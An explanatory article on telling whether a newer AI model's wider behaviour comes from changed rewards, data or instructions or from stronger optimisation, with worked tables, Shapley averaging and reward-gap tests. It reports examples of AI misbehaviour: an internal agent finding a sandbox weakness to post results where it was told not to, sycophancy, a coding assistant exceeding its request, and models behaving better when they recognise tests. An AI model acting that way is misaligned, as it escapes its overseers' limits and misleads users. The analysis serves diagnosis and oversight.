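# Attributing a widening of AI behaviour to changed specifications or to the optimiser

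## What a widening of AI behaviour is, and where its cause can lie

A new version of an AI system sometimes does more than the version it replaced. It may use tools outside its task, flatter a wider range of users, or carry a habit of speech from one setting into others. Attributing this widening means telling its possible causes apart. The designers may have changed the rewards, data, environments or instructions that specify what the system should do. Training, or the trained model, may also optimise more widely for a target that has not changed.

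Suppose a user at a software company asks a coding assistant to repair one failing test. In March the assistant edits the faulty function, reports the result and stops. After an update in April, the same request leads it to edit the function, upgrade two libraries and rewrite the deployment settings, though the user asked only for the repair. Several changes could have caused this, and the user would see the same rewritten settings in each case. The developer may have begun to reward finished projects instead of finished requests, or added practice exercises in which sweeping repairs scored well. Someone may have deleted the instruction to stay within the request, or given the assistant write access to the settings. Or the developer may have left all of that alone and trained the model for longer, or let it work for an hour instead of five minutes.

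Such changes occur between real model versions. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model showed more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" than its predecessor.

### How a system acquires its behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) divides development into stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge.

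OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a plain account of post-training for ChatGPT. The company first does supervised fine-tuning: it trains the base model on ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weighting matters as much as their content. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum,

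R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is one signal and each w its weight. A developer who adds a new term to this sum leaves every old signal as it was and still reduces the old signals' share of the total.

The finished model then goes into a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. Changes at this stage need no training. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI first rewrote the standing instructions to reduce the effect, then began restoring the older model the next day. Developers can also let a model use more computing power when it runs, so that it works through more intermediate steps before it answers or acts.

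The specification is everything designers supply to tell the system what to do: reward signals and their weights, training environments, training examples, instructions and tools. The optimiser is both the training procedure, which searches for behaviour that scores well on the specification, and the resulting trained model, which acts on the specification. A widening of behaviour is called specification-side expansion if it happened because the specification changed, and pursuit-side expansion if it happened although the specification stayed the same.

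People can deliberately change either the specification or the optimiser. A developer who trains for longer, picks a larger model or allows more computing at run time adds nothing to the specification of what the system should do, but raises the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the system pursues a reward. These choices therefore count as changes to the optimiser.

### Measuring a widening

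A behaviour has widened when it appears in a larger share of situations than before, or in more kinds of action. To measure the share, an investigator fixes a set of situations D and a rule for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour. The rate r(M) is then the average, over the situations in D, of the probability that model M responds in that way. The widening is

r(new model) − r(old model),

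with the same D and the same rule on both sides. To measure the range, the investigator lists kinds of action, such as editing files, installing software or sending messages, and counts those in which the behaviour occurs at more than some small rate. The coding assistant in the example widened in range: it moved from one kind of edit to three.

The condition that D stay the same is easy to break in live traffic, which changes with its users, so a rise in usage figures is weak evidence that the model itself changed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, but these are counts from live traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a clearer example of the problem. It studied how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it stops, and found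 that the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This apparent widening ran smoothly across model releases, whereas a more capable model should have produced a jump at each launch. Experienced users also let the agent act without manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions for users with about 750 sessions behind them, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic concluded that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably all contributed.

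Replaying old situations removes much of this difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety evaluations cover too little, represent real use poorly and look like tests to the model. Williams and colleagues instead take de-identified conversations with an earlier model, keep the opening of each, and have the new model write the next reply. Both models therefore respond to the same users and requests. Real openings should also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test and behaves well for it will show a lower rate of misbehaviour there than in use.

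A fixed set of conversations gives only a rough estimate of production rates. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, with the rates in its own production traffic. In 95% of the comparisons, the two rates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of each other, or a factor of about eleven. That precision is useful for failures whose frequencies span four orders of magnitude, but an error of that size would hide a doubling. To detect a doubling, an investigator has to run both versions on the same set rather than compare the new version's test rate with the old version's production rate.

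Agents are harder to replay than conversations, because the investigator must also rebuild the files, tools and obstacles that the agent met. OpenAI replayed cases of an agent's misconduct in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), and cautioned that a new rollout (one complete attempt at a task) might not repeat the original action because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. Investigators therefore need more than one attempt per situation. Sometimes no measure of the behaviour exists. Before the April 2025 update, none of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked flattery, and the only warning came from expert testers who felt that the model was slightly off.

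### Routes through the specification

A widening can come most directly from a change in the reward or its weights. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including fresher data and a different use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift. Because the assessment covers the changes together, it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

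Designers can also change the environments, the situations in which the model trains, without changing the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a small grid world where an apple earns one point, a collision with a monster costs one, and a shield protects against monsters but earns nothing. Two groups of agents had the same reward and differed only in the length of their training episodes, which was 25 steps for one group and 200 for the other. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are nearly always worth having then. In long test episodes, the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples.

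Training examples are a third, less visible route, because developers often reuse text that models wrote. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". A habit of one model had become part of the specification for another, though no designer intended it.

The last items on the list are instructions and tools, which act on a model without changing its weights. For example, an assistant that gains write access to a settings file can do something it could not do the day before, regardless of its inclinations.

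### Routes through the optimiser

More optimisation pressure can widen behaviour even when no part of the specification changes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them remain. The agent learns continuously, with no resets. At first it acts at random and rarely chops down a tree. As it becomes competent, it chops even when only one to three trees are left, and in most copies of the environment it destroys the whole forest. Reward then stays near zero for a long period, after which the agent learns to leave scarce trees standing. The reward function was the same throughout, but training first widened the behaviour and later narrowed it again, so more pressure does not always widen behaviour.

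The second pursuit-side route is generalisation beyond the condition in which the reward was applied. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage it tended to score answers higher when they contained creature words. The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet over training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same relative proportion as with them. This spread is pursuit-side expansion if we compare an early and a late point of one training run, with the Nerdy reward present throughout. If we instead compare a model from before that reward existed with one from after, the new reward and its generalisation both contributed, and we need some arithmetic to divide the change between them.

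The third possible cause is effort at run time. OpenAI described an internal model, built to work on its own for long periods, that was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it from outside systems, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. Persistence clearly mattered, but the newer model had also been trained differently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of run-time effort from that of training.

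### A different question from what is wrong with the system

AI alignment research has a well-known division of failures that is easy to confuse with this one. Shah and colleagues contrast specification gaming, in which designers supplied a flawed specification and the system exploits the flaw, with goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a model trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in situations that training did not cover. A model that gets stuck or acts at random has failed in some other way, because the definition requires competence.

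*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. An agent was trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Moving right had earned exactly as much in training as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

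*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a condition under which this can happen. Suppose a fraction α of training situations separates the true goal from a proxy goal such as "move right", and in the rest the best behaviour for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Suppose also that the total reward in each situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary situations and at most 1 in the separating ones, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it can accept this one whenever α is no larger than ε. The theorem does not predict which agent training will find. Designers set α when they choose the environments, so it belongs to the specification, while ε depends on how thoroughly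 the optimiser searches.

All this concerns what is wrong with a system at one time. Attribution means finding what caused a difference between two versions, or between two points in one training run. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* comes closer to this because it sorts failures by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases primarily caused them. Inductive biases are a learning method's leanings towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. But the essay still explains one system's misbehaviour, not a change. As the table shows, any answer to the question of what is wrong with a system can occur with any answer to the question of what caused a change.

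| | The specification changed | The specification stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is flawed | A developer adds a reward for users' approval, and flattery spreads | Longer training finds a high-scoring behaviour that the reward favoured all along |
| The reward is correct, but the model learned another goal | A developer drops the few levels with randomly placed coins, and the agent misses more coins | The tree-chopping agent becomes skilled enough to fell the whole forest |

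The lower left entry reverses a result from Langosco and colleagues, who found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. Removing that random placement would make the agent pursue the coin less reliably. This failure would be goal misgeneralisation, but a change in the specification would have caused the widening.

### Why an unchanged reward can still be at fault

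The upper right entry needs the most care, because a reward can be at fault even if nobody changed it. For example, a customer-service assistant might be rewarded according to the customer's rating at the end of a conversation. Early in training it apologises, explains the refund policy and earns four stars out of five. Later in the same run it happens to promise a refund that the policy forbids, and earns five. Training reinforces the promise, and soon the assistant offers refunds in disputes of every kind. This is pursuit-side expansion, since the reward stayed the same and only the amount of training changed. But the reward would have scored forbidden refunds higher from the first day, and the assistant had not yet tried one.

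A reward has a pre-existing flaw if it favoured the wider behaviour all along, even before the optimiser found that behaviour. The reward then needs fixing, even though no change to it caused the widening. The tree-chopping agent is different because its reward counted against felling the last trees, as the long period of near-zero reward showed. An investigator can distinguish the two cases by scoring examples of the narrow and wide behaviour with the unchanged reward, over a period long enough for the consequences to count, and comparing the scores.

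## Dividing a change between the specification and the optimiser

A new release usually changes both the specification and the optimiser. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant began to reward finished projects in April and also doubled the length of training. The developer can measure how often the March and April versions overstep a request, but neither figure shows how often the assistant would overstep if only the reward or only the length of training had changed.

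Write B(S, O) for the rate of the wider behaviour under specification S and optimiser O, on a fixed set of situations and with a fixed rule for recognising the behaviour. Let S₀ and O₀ be the old specification and optimiser, and S₁ and O₁ the new ones. They combine in four ways:

| | Old optimiser O₀ | New optimiser O₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Old specification S₀ | B(S₀,O₀), the old release | B(S₀,O₁), never released |
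| New specification S₁ | B(S₁,O₀), never released | B(S₁,O₁), the new release |

The two releases fill opposite corners of the table, and the difference between their figures is the widening. More testing of the released models makes these two figures more precise but does not fill the other two cells, which describe systems that nobody built.

### Producing or estimating the missing cells

Statisticians call the entries in such a table potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the value that some quantity would take if a cause were set in a particular way. For example, a person with a headache has one potential outcome an hour after taking a painkiller and another an hour after taking nothing. The effect of the painkiller is the difference between them, but only one ever happens. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply this definition to AI training. If Y(1)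 is the behaviour of the final model when a stage of training took place, and Y(0) its behaviour when the stage did not, the effect of the stage is

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

The developer can observe Y(1) in the finished model. Y(0) is counterfactual, and Zhang and colleagues estimate it without retraining the model. A release that changes both the specification and the optimiser has four potential outcomes, two of which are unobserved.

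Sometimes an investigator can produce the missing cells directly. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did so for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Over two decades, both the programs and the computers had improved. The researchers ran programs from 1996, 2001 and 2003 on a 2019 computer, and programs from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer, with a 900-second time limit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new programs on the old computer solved about as many problems as the old programs on the new computer. This suggests that better programs had contributed about as much as better hardware.

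Other investigators estimate the missing cells from data they already have. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a drop in a model's performance among several changes in the data it receives. It estimates performance under a mixture of old and new conditions by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the mixture. This takes less work than building the hybrid, but it requires old cases that resemble the new conditions. If the new specification gives an assistant a tool that no earlier version had, reweighting old records cannot show how the old model would use it.

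The parts of a hybrid must also be compatible. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, study why a bank's credit-loss forecasts change between runs, and note that a hybrid may fail to run if a new model version expects a different data format. AI systems have the same problem. If a new reward scores hour-long projects but the old optimiser stops the model after five minutes, the hybrid's results would mostly reflect the mismatch.

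How an investigator keeps the old optimiser depends on which part of the specification changed. The investigator can give new instructions and tools to the old model. New rewards, environments and training examples act through training, so the investigator has to rerun the old training procedure with them. Testing the old weights would not show their effect, because those weights were trained without them.

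### A worked example

Consider an invented release in which an investigator has managed to fill all four cells:

| | Old optimiser | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Old specification | 2% | 6% |
| New specification | 5% | 20% |

The behaviour has widened by 18 percentage points, from 2% to 20%. An obvious way to divide the rise is to replace one thing at a time and credit each replacement with the change at that step. Mei and Lin call this walk analysis and report that forecasters often use it.

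If the investigator changes the specification first, the rate goes from 2% to 5%, and changing the optimiser then takes it to 20%. The specification accounts for 3 points and the optimiser for 15. If the optimiser changes first, the rate goes from 2% to 6% and then to 20%, so the optimiser accounts for 4 points and the specification for 14. Both divisions add up to the full 18-point increase, so an investigator who builds only one hybrid will not see that the other order would nearly reverse the result.

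The two orders disagree because of the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both causes are present:

I = B(S₁,O₁) − B(S₁,O₀) − B(S₀,O₁) + B(S₀,O₀) = 20 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 11.

The new specification alone adds 3 points, the new optimiser alone adds 4, and the remaining 11 appear only with both. Walk analysis attributes all 11 to whichever change comes second.

The investigator also cannot avoid choosing an order by measuring both effects from the same starting point, because the effects then do not add up to the total. In the example, the effects measured from the old release add up to 3 + 4 = 7 points, and those measured by undoing one change at a time in the new release add up to 14 + 15 = 29, while the actual rise is 18. A biostatistics paper, *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026), finds the same difficulty in medical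 data, where the effect of changing one process depends on whether the other processes are in their treated or untreated condition, and the effects under either condition do not add up to the total.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. The new specification multiplies the old rate by 2.5 and the new optimiser multiplies it by 3, so if the two effects multiplied, the rate with both changes would be 15%. There would then be no interaction in ratios, but there would still be one of 6 percentage points. The invented release reaches 20%, so it has an interaction on both scales. An investigator should therefore publish the four rates along with any summary.

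Measurement error grows too, because the interaction combines four estimates. With 1,000 independent attempts in each cell, its standard error is

√[(0.02×0.98 + 0.05×0.95 + 0.06×0.94 + 0.20×0.80) / 1000] ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 14 points. With 100 attempts per cell the interval runs from about 1 to 21, too wide to show whether the interaction is most of the rise or hardly any of it. Differences between one training run and the next would add further uncertainty.

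### Interactions in real training

Large interactions do occur in AI training, though the best-measured ones concern efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements to language-model training one at a time and then together, measuring how much less computing a model needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the combination would need 21.7 times less computing than an older kind of network, the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. This interaction is negative because the improvements saved less computing together than their separate effects implied.

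The same experiments show why an investigator should be careful with small test models. The transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 7.9-fold efficiency advantage over the LSTM at an easy performance threshold and a 29-fold advantage at a harder one that took more computing to reach. If unwanted behaviour depends on scale in a similar way, a hybrid built at a hundredth of the real size could give the wrong figure for a missing cell. Gundlach and colleagues measured only efficiency, so their experiments don't show whether unwanted behaviour depends on scale in this way.

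### Averaging over both orders

A common response to order dependence is to average over the orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, work out the case of two causes. Their example is a person whose credit score has jumped within a year, either because the lender installed a new scoring model or because the person became richer. Each cause receives the average of its effect with the other at its old value and its effect with the other at its new value. For an AI release,

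φ(S) = ½[B(S₁,O₀) − B(S₀,O₀)] + ½[B(S₁,O₁) − B(S₀,O₁)] = ½(3 + 14) = 8.5

φ(O) = ½[B(S₀,O₁) − B(S₀,O₀)] + ½[B(S₁,O₁) − B(S₁,O₀)] = ½(4 + 15) = 9.5.

These add up to 18 and do not depend on an order. Erdil and Besiroglu used the method in 2022 to divide progress in computer vision among its sources. According to Ho and colleagues, they credited 25–70% of the gains to better algorithms, 30–55% to more computing and 10–30% to more data.

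*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists the assumptions on which the average rests. The shares must add up to the total. Causes that contribute equally in every combination must receive equal shares, and a cause that never contributes must receive nothing. If the total is the sum of two separate quantities, each cause's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

In the invented release, these assumptions determine how the rise is divided. The rise consists of 3 points that appear whenever the specification changes, 4 that appear whenever the optimiser changes, and 11 that appear only when both change. The 3 points go to the specification and the 4 to the optimiser, because the other cause contributes nothing to them. Neither cause produces any of the remaining 11 points alone, so the two are interchangeable there and each gets 5.5. The specification's total is therefore 3 +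 5.5 = 8.5 points, and the optimiser's is 4 + 5.5 = 9.5. The equal split of the 11 points is a fairness rule that the investigator adopts, and no experiment could confirm or refute it.

Because of that rule, very different releases can have the same Shapley values. In each of the three invented releases below, the specification and the optimiser receive 9 points each:

| | B(S₀,O₀) | B(S₁,O₀) | B(S₀,O₁) | B(S₁,O₁) | Interaction | Rate if only the old specification returns |
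|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes are necessary | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% | +18 | 2% |
| The changes simply add | 2% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 0 | 11% |
| Either change is enough | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −18 | 20% |

A developer who knew only the two shares could not tell whether restoring the old specification would remove the whole rise, half of it or none of it. In the main example, a developer who relied on the specification's share of 8.5 would expect the old specification to bring the rate down to 11.5%, but the rate would fall to 6%. Reporting 3, 4 and 11 avoids this mistake, and anyone who wants the averages can still compute them.

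Sometimes there is a reason to prefer one order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method for causes that form a known sequence. It changes the causes one at a time, from upstream to downstream, and attributes to each the effect of its own change. This needs far fewer hybrids than the Shapley value, but it doesn't measure how the effects might differ in another order. The method could suit a release in which the developer added a reward and then extended the training because scores were still rising. If the developer chose the reward and the training length independently, neither is upstream of the other, so the method has no order to follow.

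Dividing the specification into its parts rapidly increases the number of hybrids needed. With k separate causes there are 2ᵏ combinations, two of which are the releases themselves, so a full Shapley calculation needs 2ᵏ − 2 hybrids. Two causes need 2 hybrids, while six (reward, environments, examples, instructions, tools and optimiser) need 62. Grouping causes reduces the number, but Mei and Lin warn that it can hide interactions inside a group. The specification is one such group, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes inside it interacted in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Mei and Lin advise analysts to choose the groups before seeing any results, because a different grouping can change the shares.

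### Whether the division means anything

Every behaviour of an AI system needs both a specification and an optimiser, because a reward has no effect until a training procedure optimises for it, and the procedure can't run without a reward. One could therefore object that it makes no sense to ask how much of a behaviour comes from each.

The classic form of this argument concerns genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared two pairs of workmen. If both men in a pair lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to divide a man's height into inches supplied by genes and inches supplied by the environment.

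This argument is right about shares of a total, and nobody can say what part of the 20% in the new release belongs to the specification. But attribution concerns a difference, and we can identify what caused a difference even when shares of the total are meaningless. Suppose the mixer and the bricklayer finish ten rows on Monday. On Tuesday a faster mixer takes over, nothing else changes, and the pair finish fifteen. The change of mixer caused the five extra rows, although every row still needed both men. In the same way, if only the optimiser changed between two releases, that change caused the whole widening. Budhathoki and colleagues formally require that a cause that did not change gets a contribution of zero.

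Lewontin anticipated that people might try to divide differences instead of totals, and he criticised one version of this approach, analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a population into a genetic part, an environmental part and their interaction. He objected that the result depends on which genotypes and environments are common in that population. If two genotypes respond differently to temperature, a population living mostly in the cold may show a large genetic effect and hardly any interaction, while the full range of temperatures would show a small genetic effect and a large interaction. More than thirty years later, Northcott extended the criticism and argued that analysis of variance is a poor measure of the strength of causes.

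This criticism applies less to the two-by-two comparison, because the investigator sets the conditions instead of taking a population as it is. The comparison is a small version of the norm of reaction, which Lewontin recommended: a table of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. He thought such a table impossible for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. Developers can copy a model exactly and rerun a training procedure under another specification, so they are closer to a plant breeder, who can grow cuttings from one plant in different conditions.

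Part of his warning still applies, because four cells describe only two specifications and two optimisers, and a third optimiser could give a different answer. Effects may even change sign, since longer training first widened the tree-chopping agent's behaviour and later narrowed it. If a new specification raised a behaviour by 4 points under the old optimiser and lowered it by 4 under the new one, its Shapley value would be zero, even though it changed the behaviour in both cases. An investigator should therefore limit the conclusion to the specifications and optimisers compared.

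### Where the reply weakens

The reply to Lewontin works best when one cause changed and the other stayed the same. When both changed and the interaction is large, part of the difference has no single cause. Suppose that an update gives the coding assistant write access to deployment settings and also makes it persistent enough to keep working after a first failure. The old model, given access, might give up before it reached the settings, and the persistent model without access could not edit them. Undoing either change would remove the entire widening, so crediting each change with the amount its reversal removes would count the widening twice. The widening needed both changes, so it would be wrong to call it specification-side or pursuit-side, and the developer could stop it by reversing either one.

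A second difficulty arises when a system's outputs become part of the next specification. The two-by-two comparison assumes that an investigator can vary the specification and the optimiser independently. OpenAI described a feedback loop that breaks this assumption in its account of the creature words: reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples made the words more frequent still. In symbols, the next specification is

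S₂ = S₁ + outputs of the model trained under (S₁, O₁).

The effect of the reused answers can correctly be attributed to either the specification or the optimiser, depending on when the comparison starts. If the investigator compares the second generation with the first, the answers are new training examples, so their effect counts as specification-side expansion. If the comparison starts before the first generation was trained, the answers are a product of the optimiser, which was optimising an earlier reward.

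Lewontin saw a similar problem in genetics. Genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. An analysis of variance would record this as a genetic influence on economic success and leave out the employers. Model-written training data can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an earlier optimiser's work look like a designer's decision. Investigators can reduce the confusion by stating the starting version and treating model-written examples as a separate cause from designer-written material. They can then retrain without those examples, or replace them with an older model's answers. This becomes hard after several generations, because the model that wrote the examples had learned from an earlier model's answers.

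### Methods for filling the cells

No single method fills every cell for every kind of change. The table shows what each method can supply when both the specification and the optimiser may have changed.

| Method | Cell it fills | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running both releases on the same situations | B(S₀,O₀) and B(S₁,O₁) | Gives the total widening but no division of it |
| Versioned objectives | None directly; they define S₀ and S₁ | If the records show that S₁ = S₀, the whole widening is pursuit-side |
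| Instruction swaps | B(S₁,O₀) from the old model with new instructions; B(S₀,O₁) from the new model with old instructions | Complete only if nothing but instructions changed in the specification |
| Retraining comparisons | B(S₁,O₀) from the old procedure on the new specification; B(S₀,O₁) from the new procedure on the old specification | Covers rewards, environments and examples, at the cost of new training runs |
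| Checkpoint analysis | B(S₀,O₁) from a late checkpoint under the old specification; B(S₁,O₀) from an early checkpoint under the new one | Works when the optimisers differ only in the length of training |
| Tracing to training stages and examples | An estimate of B(S₀,O₁), from the new model with the influence of the new material subtracted | Approximates a retraining run that nobody carried out |

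## Versioned objectives: what changed and whether it rewards the wider behaviour

The two-by-two comparison requires an investigator to know exactly what the old and new specifications were. A versioned objective is a dated, retrievable record of every part of a model's specification. With one record for each release, the investigator can list what changed and then test whether the changed parts reward the wider behaviour more than the narrower one. Neither step requires a new training run, so this is an easy place to start.

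### What a usable record contains

The record has to preserve working copies of each version of a grader, because a written changelog is not enough. If a developer notes in April that it "improved the helpfulness grader" and deletes the March grader, nobody can later find out how the March grader would have scored an April answer.

| Part of the specification | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Reward models (networks that predict how people would rate an answer) | The trained network, and the formula that weights its score against the other signals |
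| Graders (programs or models that mark answers against set criteria) | The code and, if a language model does the marking, its version, instructions and settings |
| Training environments | The tasks, files and software, and how often training used each environment |
| Fine-tuning data | The examples, and who or what wrote each one |
| Instructions and tools | The full text, and the permissions of each tool |
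| Published behaviour rules | The version in force at the time |

Each part also needs the date on which training or the product began to use it, which can differ from the date someone approved it. A grader that entered training on 1 April cannot explain the behaviour of a model that finished training on 28 March.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends similar records for investigating harm by AI agents. Developers would keep a change log for each model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, and changes to the software around the model. Learning methods belong to the optimiser, but attribution still requires a record of them, because an investigator who blames a new reward must be able to show that the training procedure stayed the same.

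The record should come from what the system ran, since settings can change unintentionally. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, and the same update unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Thinking time is run-time effort, so this was a change to the optimiser, and it reduced effort. For 25 days, a list of the company's intended changes would not have matched how the model ran. A similar mistake could change a reward weight.

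Even an accurate comparison of two records usually leaves several possible causes. OpenAI, for example, said its updates to GPT-4o often combined many minor adjustments to training that it had tested independently. The investigator then has to find out which adjustments could have encouraged the wider behaviour.

### Scoring the same outputs under both versions

For the test, the investigator takes two outputs for each situation in a fixed set, one showing the narrow behaviour and one showing the wide. With the coding assistant, the narrow output repairs the faulty function, and the wide one also upgrades two libraries and rewrites the deployment settings. The two should otherwise be as alike as possible. If the wide outputs also contain better code, they may receive a higher reward for the code rather than for the wider behaviour.

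The investigator then scores every output with the old reward and again with the new one. For each version v of the reward, the gap is

G(v) = mean reward of the wide outputs − mean reward of the narrow outputs.

A positive gap means that this version favours the wide behaviour. For a task with many steps, the reward is the total over the whole task. The two gaps can combine in four ways:

| Old reward | New reward | Interpretation |
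|---|---|---|
| Favours narrow | Favours wide | The change to the reward is implicated |
| Favours wide | Favours wide | The reward had a pre-existing flaw, and the optimiser found it later |
| Favours narrow | Favours narrow | The cause may be generalisation, a failure of learning or an unrecorded input |
| Favours wide | Favours narrow | The change discouraged the behaviour, so the model may have kept a habit from earlier training |

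If the new reward favours the wide output and the old one does not, the test shows that training would now reinforce the behaviour whenever the model produced it. The test does not show how often the model produced it, or how much of the widening would have happened anyway. Answering those questions requires a training run under the old reward.

Even if both versions favour the wide output, the change may have made matters worse. If the score gap in favour of that output grows from 0.01 to 0.30, this would point to both an old flaw and a harmful change, so the investigator should publish both gaps. Comparing their sizes requires a common scale, because a developer who doubles every reward also doubles the gap without changing any preference. The investigator can divide each gap by the spread of scores that the same version gives to ordinary answers.

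An average can also hide differences that cancel out. A reward might score sweeping repairs above narrow ones in large projects and below them in small projects, giving an average gap near zero. The investigator can check for this by calculating the share of pairs in which the wide output scores higher, separately for each kind of situation.

Other parts of the specification need their own comparisons. The investigator can run the narrow and wide actions in the old and new environments and compare the rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning examples carry no score, so the investigator counts how often the wide behaviour appears in the old and new sets. OpenAI's audit of its Nerdy reward made the same kind of comparison for creature words.

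### A reweighting that reverses the preference

Consider an invented change to the coding assistant's reward. One signal measures whether the assistant did what the user asked and nothing more, and another measures how impressed users are with the result. The two outputs score as follows:

| Output | Keeps to the request | Impresses users | Reward with weights 1 and 0 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
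|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Wide | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

In March the developer uses only the first signal, and the narrow output wins by 0.4. In April the developer reduces the first signal's weight to 0.6 and gives the second a weight of 0.4, and the wide output wins by 0.04. Both signals score each output exactly as before, so an investigator who checked them one at a time would miss the reversal, which appears only in the full weighted sum.

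If w is the weight of the second signal and 1 − w the weight of the first, the gap is

G = −0.4(1 − w) + 0.7w = 1.1w − 0.4,

which becomes positive when w exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. This calculation is useful because it tells the developer how close a proposed weighting is to the point of reversal. It also shows that adding the signal did not make the reversal inevitable. If the developer had added it at 0.4 and left the first weight at 1, the narrow output would still have won, by 1.08 to 0.96.

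A lead of 0.04 looks negligible, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point during reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the penalty has strength β and training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the wide output against the narrow one by

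e^(G/β).

Suppose the model has only these two outputs and starts by giving the wide one 2% of the time. With a gap of 0.04 and β = 0.02, the rate rises to about 13%. With β = 0.01, it rises to about 53%. The second training run uses the same reward signals and weights but applies more optimisation pressure. An existing reward flaw can therefore do little visible harm for several releases and then produce a sharp widening when that pressure increases.

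### When the agent misses what the reward favours

Real models do not always find the behaviour that earns the most reward, and a failure to learn can look exactly like a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a teaching program for undergraduates. An agent starts in one corner of a grid of 25 squares and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step. Two squares are pits, which end the episode and normally deduct 10 points. The agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each move from each square and updates it with experience.

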